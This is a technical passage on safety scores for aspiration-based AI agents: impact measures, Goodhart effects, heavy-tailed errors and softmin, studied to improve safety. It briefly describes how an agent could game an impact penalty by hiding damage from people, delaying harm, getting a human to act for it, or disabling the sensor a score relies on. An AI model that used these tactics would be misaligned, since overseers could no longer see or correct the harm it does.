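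Adding up the changes instead of taking the largest one would fix this example. But the sum reaches its maximum as soon as a single fact makes it certain that the AI is on, and after that no plan can raise it further. The standard Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite then, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein reject it. They also advise against including facts too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption.

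A low-impact agent's plans also depend on how much weight its impact measure gives each fact. Naiff and Goel recount Armstrong's argument about an AI that realizes its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the orbits of the planets will deviate noticeably within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass compared with that deviation, so a strict minimizer would put its effort into correcting the orbits. Naiff and Goel conclude that an impact measure has to include some information about what people care about. This weakens the main appeal of low impact, which was that designers could leave that information out.

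### Disruption as lost options

Krakovna and colleagues try to avoid lists of facts by measuring which states the agent can still reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't, and with discounting it falls as the journey gets longer. The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s; b), the difficulty of getting from the current state s back to the baseline b. The first irreversible act brings this penalty to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

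Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0), summed over all states y

The fraction of states a plan makes unreachable rises with the damage, but each additional loss adds less to the score. Suppose a room has ten vases, each either intact or broken, which makes 1,024 states. Permanently breaking one vase makes half of those states unreachable, so the score is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all ten gives 0.999. A plan that certainly breaks one vase therefore has an expected score of 0.5, while a plan that breaks all ten with probability 0.4 and otherwise none has an expected score of about 0.4. A strict minimizer chooses the second plan, which breaks four vases on average instead of one.

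Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. This could well help, but the safety of the score would then depend on how well the system has learned those weights.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli develop in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures disruption in terms of goals instead of states. The designers pick a set of other goals, and the score is the average absolute change, compared with doing nothing, in how well the agent could achieve each one. Because gains count as well as losses, acquiring power also raises the score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the method produces cautious behaviour even when the other goals are randomly generated, so designers may not need to know which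 goals matter.

The score concerns the agent's own abilities, however, and people care about theirs. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can keep its own measured power constant by persuading a human to act for it, or by building a second agent. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a blog post that argues for the same method, lists further ways to get around it:

- The agent can delay the impact until after the period that the score covers.
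- It can take early steps that cushion a later penalty.
- It can hide its plans, because people's reactions to them would count as impact.
- It can build a device that shows it whatever observations keep its measured abilities unchanged.

Concealment is probably the most worrying of these plans for a household robot. If the robot tramples a flowerbed and the family would respond by rearranging the garden, the robot can lower its disruption score by hiding the damage.

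The post proposes blocking every action that does not make the agent's main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. This would rule out a step whose only purpose is to reduce the penalty. The post's author concedes that the test may be too strict. It also works best when actions are small, because one large action, such as going to the store and buying food, could contain a suspicious step. The test would need adapting for an aspiration-based agent, which isn't trying to maximize anything.

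### Disordering potential

Dima and colleagues compute disordering potential, the entropy of the most unpredictable future within the agent's reach, backwards from the end of the episode, where it is zero:

- H(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [−log T(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)]
- H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)), summed over the agent's actions a

Here T is the probability that the world moves to s′ after action a. The first line adds the uncertainty in how the world responds. The second line combines the agent's options as if the agent were trying to be as unpredictable as possible.

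In this model, other people are part of the world, so their choices enter through T. The examples below are derived from the two formulas and do not appear in Dima and colleagues' paper. Suppose the robot can only wait while a resident in the kitchen does one of four equally likely things, after which the episode ends. This state scores log 4, or about 1.39. If the resident is locked out and nothing else can happen, the state scores 0. The formula does not distinguish a person's freedom from a machine's ability to cause damage, so a strict minimizer prefers the state in which the resident is locked out.

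It also prefers that nobody can open the door again. If the robot keeps the key, it can leave the door locked, which leads to a single future with H = 0, or unlock it, which leads to the kitchen state with H = log 4. The score is log(exp(0) + exp(log 4)) = log 5, or about 1.61. That is higher than if the door had been open all along, because the robot has one more way to influence events. The score falls to zero only if the robot throws away the key.

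The effect grows with time. A resident who makes ten such choices adds 10 × log 4, about 13.9, to the score. Over a full day in a busy household, other people's choices would probably add more to the score than any mistake the robot might make.

One repair is to count only the entropy beyond what would arise if the robot did nothing, but this brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. Another repair is to leave people's choices out of the first formula, which would require a world model that separates people from everything else. This would also hide real dangers, such as the possibility that a robot's breakdown could cause a crowd to panic.

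### Plan length

Short plans are attractive because large disturbances usually take a lot of work. In a comment on *Defining a limited satisficer*, a blog post about agents that do only as much as they need to, one reader imagines an agent that has to light a room and considers its options in order of effort and side effects. It considers adjusting the curtains early on and launching a satellite to block the sun much later. Destroying the sun is so far down the list that the agent will almost certainly never consider it.

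Another reader objects that this assumes disturbing the world takes effort. For a powerful agent, making ten paperclips and killing everyone might take hardly more effort than just making ten paperclips, so an agent that accepts the first plan its search finds might do either. The post itself suggests testing for this by giving a system hypothetical destructive powers that take no effort to use, and checking whether it would use them.

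Even a weak agent can cause harm if it minimizes only effort, because acting carefully often takes extra steps. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable.

Plan length also depends on what counts as a step and whose steps count. Suppose three plans would each bring home ten apples, and we count them in three ways:

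| Plan | Commands the robot issues | Movements the robot makes | Movements everyone makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the market and buy apples | 3 | 2,400 | 2,600 |
| Shake a neighbour's tree until it is bare | 2 | 150 | 150 |
| Pressure a child next door into going to the market | 1 | 20 | 2,700 |

Under the first two ways of counting, the robot sends the child. Counting everyone's movements rules out that plan, but the robot then strips the tree. The ordinary trip to the market doesn't score best under any of the three.

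Designers can attach a penalty to each action, for instance 5,000 points for shaking a tree. The robot then picks the best plan that the penalties don't cover, such as cutting a branch off. With enough penalties, plan length becomes a hand-written disruption score. Fixing the step size is a more modest repair. It at least stops a designer's choice of commands from deciding the outcome, but a strict minimizer of plan length would still choose the tree. *Towards a New Impact Measure* argues that its own penalty can only increase as one divides actions more finely, a safeguard that a simple count of commands lacks.

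### Variance

For a single quantity, Dima and colleagues obtain the variance of the total from two expected values, the total itself (Q) and its square (M):

- M(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [f² + 2 × f × V(s′) + M(s′)]
- variance = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

Here f is the change in this step, V(s′) is the expected total still to come, and M(s′) averages over what the agent will do next.

Variance is zero when the outcome is certain. Suppose the total counts the apples left after the family has eaten, and two people will each independently eat one with probability 1/2. A robot that brings eleven apples ends up with ten on average and a variance of 0.5. One that brings ten and locks the cupboard has a variance of 0. Both meet the aspiration. When the uncertainty comes from other people, minimizing variance favors plans that control them.

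Dima and colleagues note that when there are several quantities, the total variance also depends on the choice of units. Suppose plan A has a variance of 20 in apples and 1 in euros, and plan B has 30 and 0.2. Plan A has the lower total, 21 compared with 30.2. Measuring money in cents makes the money variances 10,000 times larger, so plan B then has the lower total, 2,030 compared with 10,020.

Dividing each variance by the squared width of its quantity's feasibility interval makes the variances unitless. But a robot that could buy an orchard has a very wide interval for apples, so its apple variance would hardly count. Designers could instead count only the randomness that the agent itself introduces, which removes the reason to lock the cupboard. But the agent would then treat an unreliable bus as no worse than a reliable one.

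### Deviation from a default policy

With a default policy learned from watching people, Dima and colleagues score an action by

log(p̂ / π⁰(a | s)) + the expected score of the remaining steps,

where π⁰(a | s) is the probability that the default policy takes action a in state s. The number p̂ is a guess at how likely the agent is to take the action, since it hasn't settled its probabilities at that point. They suggest 1/(2 + d) for d quantities, which is 1/3 if only apples matter.

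If the default meets the aspiration, an agent that strictly minimizes divergence from it will copy it exactly, because an exact copy has zero divergence. The agent will copy bad habits too. For example, if 60% of people cut across the neighbours' lawns on their way to the market and 40% use the path, the agent will cross the lawns on 60% of its trips.

The formula behaves differently when a constant guess replaces the agent's real probability. Ignoring later steps, the lawn scores log((1/3)/0.6) = −0.59 and the path scores log((1/3)/0.4) = −0.18, so a strict minimizer crosses the lawns every time. Because the guess is constant, minimizing the score means always taking the most common action. This has the advantage of removing rare misbehaviour, but if the most common action is a bad one, the agent takes it every time.

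The criterion gives little guidance for tasks that people rarely do. Suppose the aspiration is to end up with a thousand apples for certain, and only eleven of a million recorded errands ended that way. In ten of them the shopper bought every apple in town, and in the other the shopper ordered from a wholesaler. The policy with the lowest divergence uses the two methods in the same proportions, so it buys every apple in town ten times out of eleven. If nobody ever obtained a thousand apples, π⁰ gives zero probability to some step of every acceptable plan, and all of these plans have infinite divergence. In practice, designers would give unseen actions some small probability, and the choice of plan would then depend on how they did so.

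Learning only from careful people would help with the lawns. Lindner and colleagues discuss a related option, a safe reference policy that experts design for the task, and warn that designing one can take a lot of time and is not always feasible. Neither option gives the agent a precedent for something new. The agent could ask a human whenever the default doesn't cover its task, but it would have to ask often if people want it for tasks they can't do themselves.

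### When doing nothing has the lowest score

No plan scores lower than doing nothing when the criterion is plan length, attainable utility preservation, or disruption relative to an inaction baseline. Doing nothing is harmless at home, but Lindner and colleagues note that it isn't for a system driving a car on a highway. An agent that minimized only the safety score would stay idle, and the extreme plans appear when its aspiration forces it to act.

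Researchers designed most impact measures for agents that can fall back on doing nothing. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, inaction always has zero penalty, so the agent does nothing whenever every useful plan has too large a penalty. An agent with a strict aspiration has no such fallback, because the score ranks its plans but can't reject all of them. Suppose walking to the market usually scores 0.02, and one day the road is closed. If stripping the neighbour's tree scores 0.4 and breaking into a shop scores 0.7, the robot strips the tree.

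Raising an aspiration also resembles lowering the weight μ in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, since both make the agent accept more impact in exchange for more of the task. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer could lower μ through a million steps in which the AI does nothing, and that the next step could lead straight to dangerous behaviour. Raising an aspiration could cause a similar jump. If the market sells at most 24 apples per customer, the robot might behave sensibly in tests with every aspiration up to 24, but at 25 it would have to start taking apples from the neighbour's tree. *Defining a limited satisficer* describes what most people would want, an agent that is content to leave the task undone if it can't do it without making a mess. To build such an agent, designers have to let it give up on its aspiration and decide how large a mess justifies giving up.

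Other scores reward intervention even without a task. With a starting-state baseline, disordering potential or variance, a robot that has nothing to fetch can still lower its score by restricting the people around it, because they are the main source of change, surprise and chance in a household. An aspiration about apples does not protect these people, and letting the robot decline the task would not be enough to protect them either.

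Strict minimization makes both problems worse. *Towards a New Impact Measure* quotes a warning about agents that search "through weird extremes" to reduce their impact in the twentieth decimal place. Its author suspects that such a search would count as impact because it uses energy, and that the agent might therefore search less hard, but admits not knowing how to reason about that case.

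## When does a minimized safety score stop tracking safety?

The locked cupboard and stripped apple tree examples show that minimizing a safety score can go wrong, but not how often it will. An agent that minimizes an imperfect score may still choose a plan much safer than average. This depends mostly on how large the score's errors can get and whether harmful plans tend to have the largest errors.

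### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting for a proxy can break its link to the goal. All four apply to a safety score, though here the agent looks for a low score because its designers want little harm.

The regressional kind occurs whenever the score contains noise. The plan with the lowest score probably does little harm, but noise has probably also pushed its score below its true harm. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. The effect is also mild. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a blog post that describes the same four kinds, notes that someone facing only this effect should still pick the option with the best proxy value.

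In the extremal kind, the plans with very low scores differ from the ordinary plans on which the designers checked the score. Sometimes the score is a simplification that holds only in the ordinary range, and sometimes the relationship between the score and safety changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind especially scary, because a system can start to behave very differently with little or no warning.

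The causal kind arises when an agent changes the score without changing the harm. If a robot's disturbance score counts complaints from neighbours, the robot can lower it by unplugging the phone. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that this problem disappears if one only samples situations that already have a good score. A planning agent can't rely on this, because its plans are interventions.

In the adversarial kind, someone else exploits the score. Suppose a delivery firm learns that household robots always choose the plan with the lowest disruption score. It could design a service that causes damage only just outside what the score covers. Strict minimization makes this easy, because the firm needs only one plan with the lowest score to win every order.

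### Errors that follow a bell curve

A small calculation shows how mild the regressional kind can be. Let a plan's score be its true harm plus an error, S = H + E, where H and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An average plan has a harm of 0, and negative harm means the plan is safer than average. The agent picks the lowest-scoring of 1,000 plans.

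1. The lowest of 1,000 standard normal draws is on average 3.24 below the mean.
2. The score is the sum of two such variables, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The lowest score is therefore −3.24 × 1.41 = −4.58 on average.
3. Harm and error contribute equally to the spread of the score, so on average each accounts for half of that. The chosen plan has an expected harm of −2.29.

The plan is half as safe as its score suggests, but it is still much safer than average. Its chance of being worse than an average plan is 1 in 1,001, compared with one in two for a random choice. Selecting with a perfect score would have given a plan with a harm of −3.24. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the lowest score is about −10 and the expected harm is −1.0, so more noise makes the selection less useful but not harmful.

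The result is similar when the error depends on the harm, as long as the two are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that under strong selection the goal is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the proxy. They assume a is greater than b, which guarantees this fraction is positive.

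Without that assumption the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so the lowest of 1,000 scores, again about −4.6, comes with a harm of +1.1, which is clearly worse than average. But safer plans already tended to have higher scores among ordinary plans, and a modest test would have revealed this. With jointly normal variables, a score that works on ordinary plans also works on the lowest-scoring one.

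Majka and El-Mhamdi call the case of normally distributed errors "benign". Among the best-scoring plans, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero, but the goal keeps improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that the correlation shrinks extremely slowly in this case.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors can also follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Very large errors are then much more common than under a bell curve. Financial returns are one example of a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose harm is still standard normal, but the score understates each plan's harm by an independent random amount that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. One plan in 100 then looks at least 10 points safer than it is, and one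 in 10,000 looks at least 100 points safer.

| Plans the agent considers | Expected harm of the chosen plan, normal errors | Expected harm of the chosen plan, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 | −2.3 | −0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | −3.4 | −0.003 |

When errors are normal, a wider search leads to a safer plan, but when they are heavy-tailed, an agent that considers a hundred plans does better than one that considers a million. With heavy-tailed errors, the lowest of 1,000 scores is typically around −38. Safety can't explain a score that low, because hardly any plan is even four points safer than average. The agent has found the plan with the largest error, so the score gives almost no information about the plan's harm.

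Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They write the proxy as X + V, where V is the true value and X the error. Here V is safety, the negative of harm, and X is the amount by which the score flatters the plan. The theorem states that as a threshold t rises, the average V among plans with X + V of at least t returns to the average V of all plans. It has four assumptions:

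- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If the sum of two independent draws of X is very large, this is almost always because one of them is very large. Formally, the probability that the sum exceeds x, divided by the probability that a single draw does, approaches 2 as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

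The proof relies on the flat tail of X. Far out in the tail, an error of t is almost as likely as an error of t − 1, so being one point safer barely improves a plan's chance of passing the threshold. The theorem is about a random plan from those that pass, but it also covers choosing the plan with the lowest score. When plans are independent draws, that plan is a random draw from all possible plans that score below the runner-up.

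Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average V rises without limit as the threshold does, provided that the error is independent of V, the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, and V has a finite mean but no upper limit.

Errors with an exactly exponential tail lie between these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study such errors when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. To apply this to safety, suppose harm is spread the same way and the score understates it by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 0.5. About 43% of plans then have a score of zero or less. Their average harm is 0.34, compared with 0.5 for all plans, and selecting plans with even lower scores doesn't reduce it further.

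The word "catastrophic" may suggest more than the theorem shows. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post on the same result, explains that the term comes from catastrophic forgetting in machine learning, where a model that learns a second task forgets the first but does no worse at it than chance. Since the error is independent of the true value, selecting for it leads to an average plan, not a terrible one. An average acceptable plan is probably fine in the apple example, but the safety score was supposed to avoid average plans in tasks where many acceptable plans are dangerous.

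### Errors that depend on the harm

Choosing the plan with the lowest safety score can turn out worse than choosing an average plan if the score underestimates harm most for the most harmful plans. There are good reasons to expect this pattern. If a robot tramples a flowerbed and hides the damage, the score misses that harm, whereas a robot that does no damage cannot lower its score this way. Similarly, if a score leaves out some kind of damage, its error is largest for the plans that do the most damage of that kind.

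In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed, with larger errors where the goal is low. Among plans whose proxy exceeds m, the average goal falls roughly as (η/m)^(b−1) as m grows, where η is the smallest possible error and b measures how quickly the error's tail thins out. With η = 1 and b = 3, plans whose proxy exceeds 10 have an average goal of about 0.01, so an agent that picks from them does about a hundred times worse on average than one that picks at random from all plans.

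El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the loss can even be unlimited. In their construction, the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of the goal, so checking the score for bias and uneven variance would reveal no problem. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and it is thickest where the goal is lowest.

Errors can also depend on harm in a way that merely wastes the selection. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones. Suppose a score is exact for plans whose harm is below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The agent then almost always picks a middling plan whose error makes it look very safe. With 1,000 plans, the chosen plan has an expected harm of about −0.4, although there is typically one with a harm of −3.2 that the score measures exactly. Kwa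 and colleagues say that expected harm approaches zero, the average, as selection gets stronger. The limit should be −1, because the safest middling plans need the smallest errors to reach an extreme score. Their point still holds that light tails aren't enough for selection to keep improving the result.

Dependence between a reward model's errors and true quality may matter more in practice than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score the outputs of language models, and found rewards consistent with light tails. Yet in OpenAI's work on optimizing against such models, the true objective eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models were not independent of quality.

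Designers usually know only how well a score correlates with harm on ordinary plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can be when the errors may follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. With a correlation of ρ, selecting a fraction of options smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. That threshold is about half of all options for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995, and picking the best of 1,000 would need 0.9999995, which no measure of disruption is likely to reach.

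### Two simulations

The SatisfIA team built two toy models to see when a proxy fails even though nobody chose its errors to make it fail. In both, an agent maximizes an estimate of what people value, which is the same as minimizing that estimate with its sign reversed.

In the first model, an agent shops for a household. The value of a budget is the sum of cⱼ × log(xⱼ) over all goods, where xⱼ is the amount of good j and cⱼ is its importance. The best budget gives each good a share in proportion to its importance, but the agent has only estimates of the cⱼ. The team drew random households, estimates and budgets, then ranked the budgets by estimated and by true value. The parameter σ controls the size of the errors in the estimates. At σ = 1, an estimate is typically wrong by a factor of up to 2.7, and at σ = 3 by a factor of up to 20.

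At σ = 1 there was no Goodhart effect. The average true value rose steadily with estimated rank, from about −50 at rank 200 to about −37 for the top-ranked budget. At σ = 3, it rose until about rank 950 and then fell sharply within the top 50. An agent that always picked the budget at the 95th percentile would have done better than one that always picked the top-ranked budget. The Goodhart effect was stronger with fewer goods, and with goods of similar importance.

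This is probably because errors this large often give one good nearly all the estimated importance. The favourite budget then spends almost nothing on the other goods, and the true value falls without limit as any good's share approaches zero. The estimation errors have a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. For a safety score, the equivalent would be a weighted sum of criteria with one weight far too high.

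The team expects that an agent with accurate beliefs about the errors in its estimates would correct for them and avoid the problem. *Embedded Agency* recommends the same remedy for regressional effects. The correction works if the agent knows which plans have unreliable scores. In the simple normal model, where every plan's score is equally unreliable, the correction halves all the scores without changing their order, so the agent chooses the same plan.

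The second model is closer to how a system learns from human feedback. Each state of the world consists of five quantities between −1 and 1, and a person values states according to a random polynomial. The person ranks 20 states, with some mistakes, and the agent fits the simplest polynomial that matches the ranking. The agent then ranks 1,000 new states. The team repeated this process 100 times.

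The agent's favourite state was truly among the best 100 in about a quarter of the runs, among the best 500 in about half, and among the worst 200 in about a quarter. A random state would be in the worst 200 a fifth of the time, but with 100 runs that difference could easily be chance. The more reliable finding is that selecting by this proxy made very good outcomes more common without making very bad ones rarer. This is what one would expect from a badly informed proxy, since the polynomial has 1,024 possible terms and the agent saw 20 examples. Designers of a safety score for unfamiliar plans may well have similarly little information.

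### Harms that the score leaves out

The errors in all of these models are random. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a systematic error, in which the proxy omits some attributes altogether. They show that optimization drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. People may not end up worse off, because the gain in the listed attributes might be worth the loss, so the paper adds a second theorem about when the overall result is bad.

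Whether a minimized safety score stops tracking safety depends on a condition called compactness. For every level u, the set of states that the available resources allow and that are worth at least u to people must be closed and bounded, so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if the attributes a proxy omits can fall far enough, compactness holds if and only if optimizing any such incomplete proxy can push true utility below any chosen level.

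Neth argues that this condition is in one way too weak. Compactness holds in the example of happiness and beauty, yet maximizing happiness alone improves a world that starts with 2 units of each, because beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem shows only that the result would be bad if beauty could fall much further.

Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we use an S-shaped curve to rescale the value of worlds to between 0 and 1 without changing their ranking. Compactness now fails, but the agent still ends up with all happiness and no beauty, and people still prefer a balanced world.

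Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum in every best feasible state, so maximizing the proxy never leads to a best state. Actual Balance requires some omitted feature to be above its minimum today, and every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum to be worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. A world with 3 of each meets Actual Balance, because its total is 6 and the best world without beauty has a total of 4.25. A world with 2 of each fails, because its total is only 4.

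A household can easily apply Actual Balance to a safety score by asking whether it now has anything outside the score whose complete loss no improvement in the score could make up for. Almost any household could name something. Suppose the score covers noise and lawn damage, and the robot has an hour to spare. A strict minimizer will spend the whole hour creeping around every blade of grass, even though it could have spent some of that time watching a pot on the stove.

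Neth notes that these results concern the long run and don't show how quickly the damage occurs. Neth suggests stopping when things get worse, which people who pursue a proxy gradually may be able to do if they recognise the damage. A planner that computes the lowest-scoring plan in advance gives them no warning, because it can go straight to the end point on its first errand.

### Does a floor at zero stop the pressure?

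The theorem on omitted attributes assumes a proxy that always improves when a listed attribute does. Many safety scores cannot go below zero, so once a plan reaches zero, the agent has no reason to look for a better plan. If many ordinary plans reach zero, a strict minimizer treats them alike.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the best argument for this defence. They show that if a robot keeps every attribute omitted from a suitably chosen proxy exactly as it was, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. A plan that disrupts nothing beyond its task would meet this requirement. But they acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large set of unlisted attributes unchanged.

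A floor also protects against heavy-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic result. In the heavy-tailed example, if every score below −3 counts as −3, about 17% of plans tie for the lowest score. If the agent picks one of them at random, its expected harm is −0.85, about ten times the benefit of strictly minimizing over 1,000 plans without a floor. With normal errors, a random plan from the best-scoring 17% has an expected harm of −1.0, less than half the benefit of strict minimization.

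Whether the drawback matters depends on which outcomes would score below the floor. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward, which has no incentive to consider very large gains or losses. A safety score clipped at the top would have the same defect, since it would be the same for a broken window and a burned house. Clipping only the low end avoids this.

The defence fails in at least three situations. In the first, no acceptable plan reaches the floor, so the robot is still comparing small positive numbers. Combining criteria makes this more likely, because a weighted sum reaches its floor only if every criterion does so at once.

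A floor on the score also fails if harmful plans reach it more easily than ordinary ones. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 acceptable plans score 0.02 and do no real harm. The other ten score zero. Five of those disturb nothing, and five do serious harm that the score misses, perhaps because they disable the sensor it relies on. A random choice from all 1,000 plans does serious harm 0.5% of the time, while an agent that minimizes the score and breaks ties at random does serious harm 50% of the time. If every ordinary plan disturbs something, a score of zero is a reason to suspect that the score has missed some harm.

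Finally, the plan with the lowest possible score may be harmful even when the score correctly measures what it was designed to measure. For example, the robot achieved a variance of zero by locking the cupboard.

### Does the aspiration keep the search within safe limits?

The other main defence is that the agent minimizes the score only over plans that meet its aspiration. If designers choose modest aspirations, the agent might never reach the strange plans where the score is wrong.

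Reducing the number of plans does little by itself. If scores in the fourteen-apple week followed a bell curve, the lowest score among all possible plans would be about 5.6 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest among plans that end with exactly fourteen apples would be about 4.9 below, so the agent would still be choosing a very unusual plan.

It matters more which plans the aspiration removes. It removes plans that overshoot the task, such as buying an orchard, so it protects against errors in the safety score on those plans, but not against errors about things unrelated to apples, such as noise, privacy or the neighbours' trust.

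A limit on which plans are possible can even cause the failure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes two correlated quantities that follow a bell curve, but only combinations within a certain distance of the centre are possible. If one quantity is the score, the other is the harm, and the distance is 3, searching more plans at first finds ones with lower scores and less harm. But near the lowest possible score, the limit determines how low the harm can be, despite the correlation. A plan with a score of −2.9 can have a harm no lower than −0.77, and the only possible plan with a score of −3 has a harm of 0, the same as an average plan. The safest possible plan has a harm of −3 and a score of 0, so a strict minimizer with enough plans to choose from will not choose it.

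Designers could check for such problems by testing the score on plans drawn from the acceptable set, which is more informative than testing it on errands in general. But the agent searches much more thoroughly than any test. Suppose one acceptable plan in 100,000 does serious harm and has a very low score. If the designers examine 1,000 random plans, they have a 99% chance of finding none of these. An agent that minimizes the score over the 965,644 acceptable plans of the fourteen-apple week would almost certainly have several such plans to choose from, and would rank them first.

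## Does random choice weighted by safety (softmin) remove the pressure?

Softmin weakens the pressure but does not remove it. The agent chooses plans at random, but still gives more weight to those with low safety scores, where lower means safer. One parameter limits how far these weights can depart from a base distribution. This limit protects against plans with misleadingly low scores, but it also prevents the agent from ruling out plans whose high scores correctly mark them as dangerous.

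### The rule

In the algorithm of Dima and colleagues, softmin governs the draw of the candidate actions. If L(a) = Σ αⱼ gⱼ(a) is the weighted sum of the safety criteria, the agent draws action a with probability

p(a) = b(a) × exp(−β L(a)) / Z.

Here b(a) is the base distribution and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dima and colleagues use the simplest base, which gives every eligible action the same probability. With β = 0 the agent ignores the score, and as β grows its choice approaches the argmin.

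The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the score. With β = 2, a plan that scores one point lower is 7.4 times as likely, and one point may be a lot on one scale and almost nothing on another. The SatisfIA team therefore suggests setting β automatically:

β = η / (highest score − lowest score).

With a uniform base, the lowest-scoring action is then always e^η times as likely as the highest-scoring one. That ratio is 2.7 for η = 1, 148 for η = 5 and about 22,000 for η = 10.

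### A cap on misleading scores

The automatic setting limits how much likelier softmin can make any action.

1. Dividing p(a) by b(a) gives exp(−β L(a)) / Z.
2. The numerator is at most exp(−β × lowest score).
3. Z is an average of exp(−β L) over the base distribution, so it is at least exp(−β × highest score).
4. The ratio is therefore at most exp(β × (highest − lowest)), which is e^η.

If the harm h(a) that an action does is never negative, multiplying by h(a) and summing over actions shows that the expected harm under softmin is at most e^η times the expected harm under the base distribution. If a random acceptable errand does one cent of damage on average, softmin with η = 1 does at most about 2.7 cents on average, however badly the score is designed.

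The cap is often much tighter in practice. *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a blog post about agents that optimize only partway, derives a limit that covers any reweighting of a base distribution. For softmin, this limit means that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, where q is the base average of exp(−β(L − lowest score)). The value of q lies between e^(−η) and 1. Quantilizers have a bound of the same form.

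The cap applies to one draw, but the basic aspiration algorithm draws two candidates independently before it mixes them. Each draw can contribute a factor of e^η, so the cap for a whole step is e^(2η) relative to an agent that draws both candidates from the base. The version for d quantities draws d + 2 candidates, which raises the cap to e^((d+2)η). The cap also loosens over an episode of many steps.

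### The same cap protects dangerous plans

Swapping the highest and lowest scores in the derivation shows that no action's probability falls below e^(−η) times its base probability. If a plan to burn down the market has a base probability of one in a thousand, an agent with η = 5 chooses it with a probability of at least 1 in 150,000, even if it has by far the worst score.

Raising η therefore suppresses openly dangerous plans but also gives more weight to any dangerous plan that happens to get a low score. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, all equally likely before weighting. One does serious harm that the score misses, and it scores 0. Another 100 are openly dangerous and score 1. The remaining 899 are harmless and score 0.5.

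| η | Chance of the hidden dangerous plan | Chance of an openly dangerous plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 0.06% | 14.2% |
| Strict minimization | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The total is lowest when e^η equals the number of openly dangerous plans divided by the number of hidden ones, which here gives η = 4.6. With ten hidden plans instead of one, the best η would be 2.3. But designers can't count the hidden plans. If they could, they would correct the score instead.

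Softmin also works poorly when dangerous plans greatly outnumber safe ones. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) describes this as the main drawback of such policies, because with many actions the small probabilities of the bad ones add up. If only one of a million plans is safe, the agent needs an η of about 13.8 to choose it half the time. At that η, the cap is a factor of a million, which would hardly restrain a harmful plan with a misleadingly safe score.

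Neither table nor cap helps with harm that doesn't affect the score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on language models that exploit flaws in their training rewards, proves that two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio they had under the base model, however weak the penalty for departing from the base model. If the hidden dangerous plan in the example above had scored 0.5 like the harmless ones, its probability would have stayed between 0.10% and 0.11% at every η. Strict minimization would do no better, since it would choose at random among the 900 tied plans.

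### Day one of the apple harvest

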